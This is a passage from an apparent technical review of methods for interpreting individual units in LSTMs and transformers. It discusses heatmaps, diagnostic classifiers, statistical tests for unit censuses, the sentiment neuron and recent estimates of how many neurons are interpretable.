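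After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, "worst", "rude" and "bad" appeared in the negative group, and accuracy on the test set rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The process worked as it should, since inspection suggested a hypothesis and the team then checked it using the data and a retrained network. The success is modest, because counting the labels would have revealed the imbalance in seconds. The two accuracy figures also may not be comparable, because the balancing may have changed the test reviews too.

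Ming and colleagues then showed the two networks to four people from outside the project and asked which performed better, and all four chose correctly. Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16, but these four judged the same pair of networks, so the result is closer to one success than to four independent ones. One of the four also at first mistook the blocks of units for separate layers.

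The record is less encouraging when other people use these tools on their own problems. Liu, Fella and Liao (2018), in *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on 1,010 website privacy policies to predict the next word and to recognise 40 vague terms such as "may" and "as needed". The network produced 200 numbers for each word, and they hypothesised that some would encode vagueness. They loaded the numbers into LSTMVis and looked for phrases similar to ones they had selected.

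Some of the matches look sensible, such as "under the following conditions" for "under the same circumstances". But Liu and colleagues note that they picked the examples by hand and that not all the matches were closely related. The phrase "necessary or appropriate to" matched "your right to", which shares its last word but isn't obviously vague. The researchers decided against a quantitative evaluation because they lacked a large dataset with consistent labels for vagueness. This was an honest choice, but it left the hypothesis about as uncertain as it was before they used the tool.

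The developers of LSTMVis say they aim to provide "clues for further analysis", but others have described the tool in stronger terms. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) write in their survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* that it lets users "perform hypothesis testing". The developers are partly responsible for this stronger description, because in their own conclusion they mention using annotations to "verify or reject" hypotheses.

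Inspecting the top-ranked matches can provide evidence against a hypothesis. For example, if someone thinks that a set of units marks noun phrases, finding that half of the matches are verb phrases counts against that idea. It is much harder to support a hypothesis this way, because 50 top-ranked passages don't show how the units behave in the rest of a million-word corpus.

It is hard to tell how often users test further. Nearly a year after the release of LSTMVis, about 400 programmers had bookmarked the code and more than 95 had made copies to modify. According to the website's logs, only about 10% of visitors tried the demo, mostly on the example datasets. These figures measure interest in the tool. Judging whether inspection produces good hypotheses would require counting how many hypotheses users formed and how many survived testing, and the developers report no such count.

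Largely the same team later moved away from individual units. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a tool for debugging translation systems, reports that the team considered line charts like those in LSTMVis, but the scientists they consulted rejected them as too noisy. The new tool treats the whole state as one point and finds the 20 closest states from a large sample of training sentences. It also lets the user make changes and see their effects.

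In the paper's main example, a system translating a German sentence about streets growing dark leaves out the word "dark". The states nearest to the one for the German word come from similar uses of it, which suggests that the system processed the word correctly. The analyst then finds that "dark" was almost as probable as the word the system chose, but that the system's search for the best sentence never included it. Forcing the system to use "dark" at that point produces the correct translation. The analyst can therefore use the tool both to form a hypothesis and to test it, but changing an output word can't show what any particular unit does.

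## The case for testing hypotheses on the whole hidden state

The LSTMVis team moved away from single units partly because scientists found the plots too noisy. A more radical view is that browsing single units is the wrong way to study a recurrent network, however good the display. On this view, a researcher should first hypothesize what information the network stores, and then test whether the hidden state contains it, however many units it is spread across.

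The best case for testing hypotheses on the whole hidden state comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They began by giving heatmaps a fair test, reading them on a network small enough to show every unit at once.

### Four suggestive cells out of fifteen

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs, each with 15 units, to do arithmetic. Each expression consists of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and a pair of brackets around every operation, as in (10 − (5 + 3)). The network reads one symbol at a time and must give the answer at the end. The training expressions contained up to seven numbers, and the test expressions up to nine, which takes 33 symbols. Most of the networks handled new expressions well, and their errors grew slowly as the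 expressions got longer. The researchers analysed the best network.

To solve such a problem from left to right, it helps to know whether to add or subtract the next number. Removing the brackets from (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) gives 5 − 2 + 3 − 7, so the 3 is added even though a minus sign comes just before it. Hupkes and colleagues call the sign that currently applies the "mode". They plotted all 15 units on three expressions, with the mode printed alongside, and commented on four cells:

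| Cell | What the colours suggest | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes sharply when the mode goes from plus to minus | Other rules could produce the same change |
| 12 | Changes at the same points | Has hardly any direct influence on the answer |
| 10 | Might mark the part of the expression that a minus sign covers | The researchers say only that it "could" |
| 15 | Reacts to minus signs | Seems to have other functions too |

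They didn't hide the other units, but they still couldn't establish what these four did. Cell 1, for example, might simply flip at every minus sign. Such a cell would match the mode for most of the expression above, differing only after the inner bracket closes, when the mode goes back to minus without a new minus sign. Three expressions may not contain enough such moments to rule out this simpler rule. Cell 12 is hard to interpret for a different reason, because a unit with little direct effect on the answer could still matter by influencing other units at the next step.

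Hupkes and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can suggest where to look but can't establish anything firm or quantitative. People can inspect only a few units on a few examples, miss features spread over several units, and struggle to interpret a unit with several roles. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* lists much the same limitations but still recommends using visualisation alongside other methods.

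A feature spread across several units can escape notice in heatmaps of single units. Suppose unit A holds the mode plus the current bracket depth, and unit B holds only the depth. If the depth varies much more than the mode, both heatmaps will look like depth, but subtracting B from A gives the mode exactly.

Only the objections about features spread across units and units with multiple roles count against studying single units. A researcher could address the small samples and the lack of quantitative evidence and still study a single unit, by scoring cell 1 against the mode on thousands of expressions.

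### Writing down what each strategy predicts

Hupkes and colleagues took the more general route and tested the whole hidden state. They compared two strategies for solving an expression from left to right. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total of everything so far. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, setting earlier results aside until it needs them. Applied to (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), they hold these values:

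| Symbols just read | Mode (cumulative) | Running total (cumulative) | Current bracket (recursive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | + | 5 | 5 |
| − | − | 5 | 5 |
| (( | − | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | − | 3 | 2 |
| − | + | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | + | 6 | −1 |
| ) | − | 6 | −1 |
| + | − | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | − | −1 | 6 |
| )) | + | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies end with the right answer, so the network's output can't distinguish them. After the 3, however, the cumulative strategy holds 6 and the recursive strategy holds −1. A diagnostic classifier tests which of these values is easier to recover from the network:

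1. The researcher runs a strategy on many expressions and records its value $z_t$ after every symbol.
2. The researcher runs the trained network on the same expressions and records its 15 units after every symbol, without changing the network.
3. An algorithm finds the weights $w_1$ to $w_{15}$ and the constant $b$ that best predict the strategy's values from the units:

$$\hat{z}_t = w_1 h_{t,1} + w_2 h_{t,2} + \dots + w_{15} h_{t,15} + b$$

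4. The researcher repeats this for the rival strategy and compares the fits.

The formula is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might do the arithmetic itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. A weighted sum of 15 units can subtract unit B from unit A, but it can't do much other arithmetic, and it has far too few adjustable numbers to memorise thousands of expressions.

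### How well the strategies fit

The cumulative strategy fit much better than the recursive one. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the strategy's values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for about 90% and 27% of the variation, respectively. A classifier for the mode was right at least 98% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time with nine.

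The fit was excellent when the brackets piled up on the left, as in (((5 − 3) + 2) − 4), but poor when they piled up on the right, as in (5 − (3 − (2 − 4))). This weakens the result, because in left-hand expressions the running total and the value of the current bracket are identical at every step, so a good fit there can't favour either strategy. Even a network that ignored brackets would hold the right total on these expressions. The overall correlations are still evidence against the recursive strategy, because most expressions with nine numbers mix the two kinds. But the network may keep a running total and handle brackets badly, which would be consistent with its much larger errors on right-hand expressions.

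The classifier's predictions also changed a little at every symbol, while the strategy's total stays constant until the next number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues therefore say only that the network "roughly approximates" the cumulative strategy, and suggest a refined version that takes in information more gradually. The strategy has an advantage over the heatmaps because it made numerical predictions, which let the researchers see where it went wrong.

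### What would count against a claim about a unit

Leavitt and Morcos argue more generally that researchers rely too much on intuition when they interpret networks. They think a picture of one unit encourages people to assume that the picture is typical of the unit, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour, and that the unit is typical of the network. The quotation heatmap encourages all three assumptions. They also compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already have in mind, and advise readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

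They rank the bare existence of a selective unit low, unless strong earlier evidence suggested that no such unit would exist. The doubts of 2015 were hardly strong evidence, so by this standard the quotation cell was a modest discovery.

Their suggestion that researchers should focus on patterns across many units is less well supported. The evidence comes largely from image classifiers, including the pair's own experiments, in which training networks to have less selective units reduced accuracy little or even improved it. Those experiments measured selectivity for image classes, which may be a poor guide to quotation cells in an LSTM. They also cite a study of language networks in which ablating selective units did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

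Their demand for claims that could turn out to be false is harder to dispute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, take it up and add that such a claim needs a stable unit, predictable effects when someone changes it, and clear criteria for failure. For a quotation cell, the claim might be:

- In a book that the network has never processed, the cell is above 0.5 at 95% of the characters inside quotations and below 0.5 at 95% of those outside.
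- Setting the cell to its "outside" value in the middle of a quotation at least halves the probability of a closing mark.
- The same change alters the probability of a line break by less than a tenth.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but stating them in advance makes the hypothesis falsifiable. The third condition matters because a change that disrupts every prediction would also lower the probability of a closing mark.

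Leavitt and Morcos would also want a comparison with a combination of units, and a diagnostic classifier can supply one. If $w$ is the classifier's list of weights, a researcher can remove what the classifier reads from the hidden state $h$ by computing

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

If all the weight is on one unit, this formula sets that unit to zero, so ordinary ablation is a special case. If removing the full combination worsens the prediction of closing marks more than removing the best single cell does, the network relies on more than that cell.

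### Whether the network uses what the classifier finds

Hupkes and colleagues take a classifier's high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the information the classifier predicts. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, objects that high accuracy shows only a correlation, which in Harding's terms is evidence of Information but not of Use. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, and classifiers could still learn to predict it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this inference, that a network computes what a classifier can read from it, as an example of a mismatch between measurement and claim. Classifiers can also do well on untrained networks.

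Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, dealt with the objection by changing the network's state. They tested whether a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units gave a higher probability to the verb that agrees with its subject. In "The key to the cabinets is", the model has to retain the information that "key" is singular despite the plural "cabinets" before the verb. They trained classifiers to predict singular or plural from the model's state. They then paused the model just after the subject, nudged its state so that the classifiers' predictions moved slightly towards the correct answer, and let it continue.

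The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first gain is only three more correct answers, so the second, about 18 more, is better evidence. These results suggest that the classifiers had found information that affects the choice of verb, though this isn't a practical way to improve a model because the researchers had to supply the correct answer.

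This won't hold for every property. Belinkov contrasts the result with a later study in which removing a property from a language model's state did not necessarily reduce performance much, even when a classifier could predict that property accurately.

Giulianelli and colleagues also found that the way the model stores number changes over the sentence. Classifiers trained on the state at the subject worked poorly a few words later, while those trained at one word between the subject and the verb worked fairly well at the others. A person following one unit might therefore see it stop encoding number while the network as a whole still encodes it.

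Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, more directly compared units that visibly track a variable with the whole state. They trained networks to see a row of items and then produce the same number of responses. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly rose and fell with the count. Copying both units' values from one sequence into another should have transferred the count if they controlled it, but the network then behaved correctly in only 39.9% of trials. Transferring the count through a learned combination of units worked in 82.6%.

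This is a good warning against trusting a plot, but the comparison isn't quite fair. An algorithm trained the combination to make such transfers work, while the researchers picked the two units by eye. The old count may also have remained in the LSTM's memory cells, since the description of the swap mentions only the hidden state.

Learned combinations of units can fit more than one program if the method for combining them is flexible enough. In GRUs on the same task, Grant and colleagues found that a more flexible method fitted two different counting programs with over 95% accuracy. One program keeps a single count that goes up and then down, and the other keeps two counts and compares them. Both fit because the single count is the difference between the other two.

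### A different question from the base rate

Even a perfect diagnostic classifier can't show how many units are individually interpretable. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a classifier for sentence length will be accurate whether one cell counts the words or several encode the length together. This suits their purpose, since they want to know what the network keeps track of. But someone who wants to know whether the network has a counting cell learns very little from the classifier's accuracy.

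The comparison also favours the whole state because a classifier can put all its weight on one unit. On the data used to fit it, the best combination can therefore never do worse than the best single unit. High accuracy for the combination is no evidence against single units unless the researcher also reports the single units' scores. Hupkes and colleagues give the accuracy of the mode classifier but no score for cell 1 or cell 12 alone, and either cell might have done nearly as well. The size of the classifier's weights hints at how much each unit matters, and later researchers used such weights to rank units.

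Researchers who test the whole state also still have to come up with hypotheses. Belinkov notes that they must define a property before they can train a classifier to find it, so a feature that nobody has thought of will stay hidden. Browsing heatmaps can turn up surprises. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, now recommend classifiers mainly as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the network's state. The LSTMVis paper gives looking at units much the same role.

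Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, sensibly suggest handling the disagreement by treating the choice between single units and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test. Someone who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the state carries the same information, and someone who finds a pattern across the state should check whether a few units are enough to explain it. For the arithmetic network, the second check would mean scoring each of the 15 units against the mode on the same expressions used for the classifier.

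## How many units are clean when every unit is scored

Scoring the 15 units of the arithmetic network against the mode takes 15 comparisons. An LSTM trained on ordinary text may have a thousand memory cells, and finding a base rate requires comparing each of them with every property on a list. With that many comparisons, some cells will match a property by chance. The measured base rate also depends on several choices that have little to do with the network.

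### A census of 1,024 cells

Suppose a researcher trains an LSTM with 1,024 memory cells and labels 100,000 characters of new text with 20 properties, such as being inside a quotation. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every cell and every property, which makes 20,480 comparisons, and counts a match whenever the p-value is below 0.001. An unrelated pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing this test, so about 20 pairs will pass even if no cell tracks any of the properties. These pairs will mostly involve different cells, so about 2% of the cells will look clean.

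The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match to 5%, the researcher would need a p-value below about 0.0000024.

This gets rid of false matches, but the cells that pass still may not be clean, because a p-value depends on both the strength of a match and the amount of data. With 100,000 independent characters, a correlation of 0.0104 gives a p-value of 0.001. A cell with that correlation shares about 0.01% of its variation with the property, too little to notice in a heatmap, so the researcher also needs to set a minimum score.

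Some scores are much easier to pass than others. The table compares two cells on accuracy and on intersection over union, which falls when a description is too broad or too narrow. One cell is on at 95% of the characters inside quotations and 5% of those outside, and the other is never on.

| Cell | Share of text in quotations | Accuracy | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 20% | 95% | 0.79 |
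| Mostly right | 2% | 95% | 0.28 |
| Never on | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Never on | 2% | 98% | 0 |

If quotations are rare, the dead cell has the higher accuracy. A census that required 90% accuracy would count every dead cell as a match for every rare property.

Adding properties to the list can raise or lower the base rate. A cell that tracks line length can pass only once line length is on the list. But a clean unit has to follow a single property, so a cell that passed as a bracket cell may fail once strings are added, if it is also active inside strings. The base rate also depends on whether the researcher counts memory cells, entries of the hidden state or both, and whether they include cells that never change. In a network where 70% of cells never change, leaving them out more than triples the base rate. A figure such as "5% of the cells are clean" is therefore incomplete without the property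 list, the score, the threshold and the set of units.

### Why 100,000 characters may count as 1,000

The p-values above treat each character as separate evidence. But quotations come in long runs and many memory cells change slowly, so neighbouring characters mostly repeat the same evidence.

The lag-one correlation measures this. It is the correlation between a series and the same series one step later. If quotations average 150 characters and the gaps between them average 300, the lag-one correlation of the labels is about 0.99. A memory cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 has the same lag-one correlation if its inputs are unrelated from one character to the next. For two series of length $n$ with lag-one correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ that fade steadily over longer gaps, the number of independent observations is approximately

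$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2}$$

When both correlations are 0.99, 100,000 characters carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and chance correlations are ten times as large as the researcher assumed. About 74% of unrelated pairs would exceed the cutoff of 0.0104. If all the cells and properties were this slow, the census would include about 15,000 false matches instead of 20. The correct cutoff for a p-value of 0.001 would be about 0.104.

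The formula is only approximate, and a real network contains both fast and slow cells. Sliding the labels along the text keeps their runs intact, so the researcher doesn't have to model any of this. For the whole census, the procedure is:

1. Calculate all 20,480 correlations on the real text.
2. Slide all the labels by the same random distance, at least a few thousand characters, and move whatever runs off the end to the beginning.
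3. Calculate all the correlations again, and record only the largest.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and find the value that the largest correlation exceeds in only 5% of the slides.

Any pair that exceeds this value on the real text counts as a match. A network with no real matches would produce at least one false match only about one time in 20. Recording the largest of the 20,480 correlations corrects for multiple comparisons and accounts for cells that behave alike.

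The procedure rules out only chance. A cell that follows informal language will correlate with quotations because characters in novels speak informally, and it will still correlate after any correction. The test can also be too strict for properties that recur at regular intervals. If line breaks come about every 70 characters, sliding the labels by a multiple of 70 partly lines them up again, so a real line-length cell needs a higher correlation to pass.

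### What a sample of 100 can show

A computer can easily score every cell, but people judging by eye may only get through a random sample. If five cells in a sample of 100 are clean, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 2% to 11%. In a network of 1,024 cells, that is about 22 to 114 clean cells. This is the best case, because it assumes that the researcher chose the 100 cells at random and applied the same criterion to each. Karpathy's 5% came without a sample size, so nobody can calculate such an interval for it.

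### Ranking every unit by its usefulness

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, scored every unit in two kinds of LSTM. One was the 2,000-unit part of a translation system that processes the source sentence, and the other was a language model trained on the same text. Software labelled each word in 20,000 sentences with its part of speech, finer grammatical form or category of meaning, such as "month of the year".

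Their method, linguistic correlation analysis, starts with a diagnostic classifier that predicts the label from all the units. To the classifier's ordinary loss, they add two penalties on its weights $\theta$:

$$\lambda_1 \sum |\theta| + \lambda_2 \sum \theta^2$$

The first penalty pushes small weights to zero, so the classifier uses fewer units. The second tends to spread weight across units that behave alike instead of putting it all on an arbitrary one. A unit's importance for a label is the absolute value of its weight.

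To rank units for a whole set of labels, the algorithm takes the smallest group of units that makes up a given share of each label's total weight. It then raises the share step by step and adds new units to the ranking as they appear. For example, suppose that the weights for "noun" are 5 on unit A, −3 on B and 2 on C, while the weights for "verb" are −6 on D, 2 on C, 1 on B and 1 on E:

| Share of total weight | Noun units | Verb units | Added to the ranking |
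|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | D | A, D |
| 80% | A, B | D, C | B, C |
| 100% | A, B, C | D, C, B, E | E |

Dalvi and colleagues counted how many units it took to reach 25% of the weight for different labels in the translation system. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. The full stop at the end of a sentence and question adverbs such as "where" needed fewer than ten, and months needed only a couple. This makes sense, since there are twelve months but thousands of nouns. The base rate therefore depends heavily on which properties are tested. Testing for months, negation and full stops would turn up many more clean units than testing for nouns and verbs.

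However, the weights depend on the classifier as well as the network. If two units carry the same information, a stronger second penalty divides the weight between them, so the property appears to involve more units. A unit with a narrow range of values also needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with a wide range.

Some single units look very good. The ten words that most strongly activate unit 1925 are nine months and "presidential", and the top ten for unit 1590 are all numbers. But these lists, like any check that includes only active cases, don't show how a unit responds to other words. March, June and November are missing from unit 1925's list, and we can't tell from the list whether the unit responds to them a little less strongly or not at all.

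### The top and bottom tenth

To test the ranking, the researchers kept only the top or bottom 10% of units and set the rest to zero. They also retrained the classifier on each group separately. These are the results for English parts of speech:

| Units kept | Translation, original classifier | Translation, retrained | Language model, original classifier | Language model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
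| All | 93.5% | – | 92.9% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 62.4% |

The bottom-ranked units look useless with the original classifier, partly because they were ranked last for having almost no weight in it. A classifier retrained on the bottom tenth of the translation system's units predicts the part of speech correctly 80.6% of the time. The ranking therefore puts the more informative units first, but it doesn't separate units that carry grammatical information from units that don't.

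All these figures are less impressive given that assigning each word its most common tag, without looking at the network, is right 91.6% of the time. This is close to the full classifiers and better than either top tenth. The full classifier did worse than this majority baseline in two cases, scoring 88.0% against 89.5% for French grammatical forms in the translation system and 92.4% against 92.8% for French parts of speech in the language model. The paper's text mentions only the second case.

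The baseline is hard to beat because it has direct access to the words. But a unit can rank highly for "article" by responding to "the" and "a", whatever the context. The evidence that the networks use context is stronger for categories of meaning, where the translation system's classifier scored 90.1% and the baseline scored 84.2%.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, controlled for word memorisation by giving each word an arbitrary label and training a classifier to predict it. With all 3,072 units of ELMo, the recurrent model in their comparison, a classifier was right about 77% of the time on the arbitrary labels and 96% on real parts of speech. With only the 368 top-ranked units, accuracy fell to about 58% on the arbitrary labels but hardly changed on the real ones. Using fewer units therefore makes it harder for the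 classifier to rely on memorising words.

They chose 368 because it was the smallest set they found that came within half a percentage point of the full accuracy. When they allowed a loss of two points, they needed only 153. So 12% or 5% of the same network's units seem to be devoted to parts of speech, depending on the tolerance. For phrase boundaries, the figure fell from 32% to 20%. For categories of meaning, it stayed at 10%, because the smallest set they found was the same under both tolerances.

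None of these percentages is a base rate of clean units, because a unit can help a group of units predict the part of speech without tracking any part of speech on its own. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) comes closer by measuring how sensitive each LSTM unit is to each label. It reports that some units specialise in a subset of the labels, but a unit that specialises in several unrelated labels still wouldn't be clean.

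### One sentiment unit among 4,096

The most famous unit found by scoring is in a network that OpenAI trained to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used a variant of the LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units and trained it for about a month on 82 million reviews, without labels showing which were positive.

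The researchers then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from the units, using a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. According to OpenAI, they noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, looked further, and found one that predicted sentiment very well by itself. Applying a threshold to this unit's value classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units scored 92.88%.

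Picking the best of 4,096 units can't explain a score like this. On a test of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, the best of 4,096 units unrelated to sentiment would score about 56%. Reviews by different people are also much closer to independent than neighbouring characters are.

The paper includes a heatmap of the unit's value over six reviews. Radford and colleagues say they selected these at random from 100 "high contrast" reviews, so the heatmap shows the unit at its best. This selection hardly matters here, because the accuracy figure covers the whole test set.

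The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% doesn't show that the single unit represents almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains, as they suggest, because the other units might contain much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the unit. The classifier did only slightly worse without it, and sometimes better. They also found that 100 randomly chosen units together could predict sentiment better than the sentiment unit did.

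The unit is therefore a good detector of sentiment, but the network also represents sentiment elsewhere. The unit may still affect the text the network generates. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 during generation, the network produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

One clean unit in 4,096 is about 0.02%, but that isn't the network's base rate either. The researchers looked for only one property, and many of the other 4,095 units might track something else. The network was also trained on text where that property matters unusually often.

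### Two ways to avoid choosing the cells

Units can also be scored without starting from a list of properties. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, borrowed a technique from engineering. They took each cell out of a trained network with its own weights, fed it a signal that either jumps from 0 to 1 or rises and falls regularly, and measured the response. One measure is the settling time, which is how long the cell takes to get close to its final value after the jump.

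Hasani and colleagues reported measurements for every cell in a 64-cell network that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time and classified them, so the cells were not cherry-picked. About 20 cells settled quickly, about ten settled slowly, and the rest fell in between. About half the cells moved in the same direction as the input and half in the opposite direction.

But the measurements show only how a cell responds, not what it responds to. A quotation cell and a bracket cell both have to hold a value for a long time, so this kind of test might not distinguish them. Isolating a cell also removes the signals it normally receives from other cells, which could change its behaviour.

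Researchers can also study a task where they know what the network must keep track of. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used strings with six kinds of bracket. Each kind has to balance, but different kinds can overlap, as in ( [ ) ]. To predict which characters can come next, a network must track how many brackets of each kind are open. The researchers trained LSTMs with eight units, and in the one they plotted, six units rose and fell with the six counts.

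This gives a rate of 75%, 15 times Karpathy's estimate. However, the researchers judged the match by eye and gave no score for any unit. They also chose the networks to plot from those with perfect accuracy on the test strings.

Much of the high rate is explained by the task, which requires little more than keeping six counts, and an LSTM cell is well suited to counting. Suzgun and colleagues also found that an LSTM with a single unit can learn strings with one kind of bracket, which makes the base rate 100%. The rate may be much lower on harder tasks. When brackets of two kinds also had to close in the right order, the best LSTM processed only 48% of the short test strings correctly, and its plots showed what the researchers called a complex counting strategy.

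### Estimates of 90% in transformers

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that most individual units in modern language models are interpretable. Their evidence comes from transformers, which access earlier words directly instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step. Each transformer layer contains many units, usually called neurons, and the network computes their values afresh for every token (a word or piece of a word).

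Earlier research on transformers found a low rate under a strict rule. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. These conditions test for both missed cases and false alarms.

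In a model with 66 billion weights, 5,351 of about 2.4 million neurons qualified, or roughly 0.2%. In some layers, more than 70% of the neurons were never active across over 20 million tokens, and excluding them would raise the rate. The rule also covers only one kind of property, so a neuron that perfectly tracked French text or legal language would fail it.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is at the other extreme. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can go both positive and negative counts as two.

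In the translation system that Dalvi and colleagues studied, one unit was strongly positive on present-tense verbs like "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense forms like "misappropriated". To count this unit as clean, we have to decide whether "verb tense" is one property or two. We can avoid that decision by counting the positive and negative poles separately, since each responds to a single tense and passes on its own.

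"One main job" is also a looser requirement than following one property. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that extended to related phrases. It would be hard to capture with a fixed rule like those Voita and colleagues used, and someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its uses unrelated.

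In a long note, Cammarata calls the single number a rough guide and explains that it changes with how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with Cammarata as a co-author, reports more measurements on a related model. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than any other. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy.

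That is an impressive result, but random text is an easy comparison. Describing a month neuron as "dates and politics" would also be enough to tell passages about July from random ones. Passages with near misses, like "presidential", would better test whether the description is too broad.

In November, Anthropic, another AI company, published related findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs are about unrelated subjects, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", as in the software John the Ripper and the Gospel of John.

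They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some sentences and an unrelated one in others, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are clean.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The sentiment unit nearly matched the classifier that used all 4,096 units, so it may be an unusually good case.

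A high share of clean neurons also wouldn't necessarily make a model easy to read. Tigges and colleagues found that their model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations for each token and set the rest to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest did.

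### What separates 5% from 90%

Some of the gap comes from differences between the networks. Karpathy's best LSTMs had only hundreds of memory cells, while Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, enough to dedicate one to something as narrow as the Titanic. A memory cell also has to carry information forward through unrelated text, whereas a transformer neuron can stay near zero until its subject comes up.

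The criteria differ at least as much. Karpathy's 5% may leave out interpretable but dull cells, which would easily count as having one main job. Cammarata also gives most weight to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A quotation cell has to be right at every character, including those outside quotations. Many more LSTM cells might look clean if researchers judged them only at their most extreme values.

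The inspection methods were also different: Karpathy browsed coloured text by hand, while Goodfire's researchers used AI agents that can run experiments on each neuron. Cammarata notes that a 2023 automated study at OpenAI, also of a transformer, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Estimates for transformers alone have therefore risen about fiftyfold in three years, as the models, the tools and the definition of a clean neuron all changed. The difference between 5% and 90% is only eighteenfold, so it is weak evidence that recurrent networks are harder to interpret. A fair comparison would apply Goodfire's agents and criteria to an LSTM's memory cells.

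## Whether the units matter and return in other networks

Scoring units against a list of properties finds units that match properties people can name, whether or not the network depends on those units. Researchers can also pick units without interpreting them, either by removing each one and measuring how much the network's performance drops, or by retraining the network from new random weights and checking which units reappear.

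### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed each unit, one at a time, from a two-layer, 1,300-unit language model. This was the same model whose state Giulianelli and colleagues had adjusted to favour the right verb. It had learned from Wikipedia text, with no special training on subject-verb agreement. The hard test sentences again had a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy".

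The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type and singular or plural nouns. They counted how often the model gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong form, so guessing would score 50%. They then repeated the tests with each unit's activation fixed at zero, one unit at a time.

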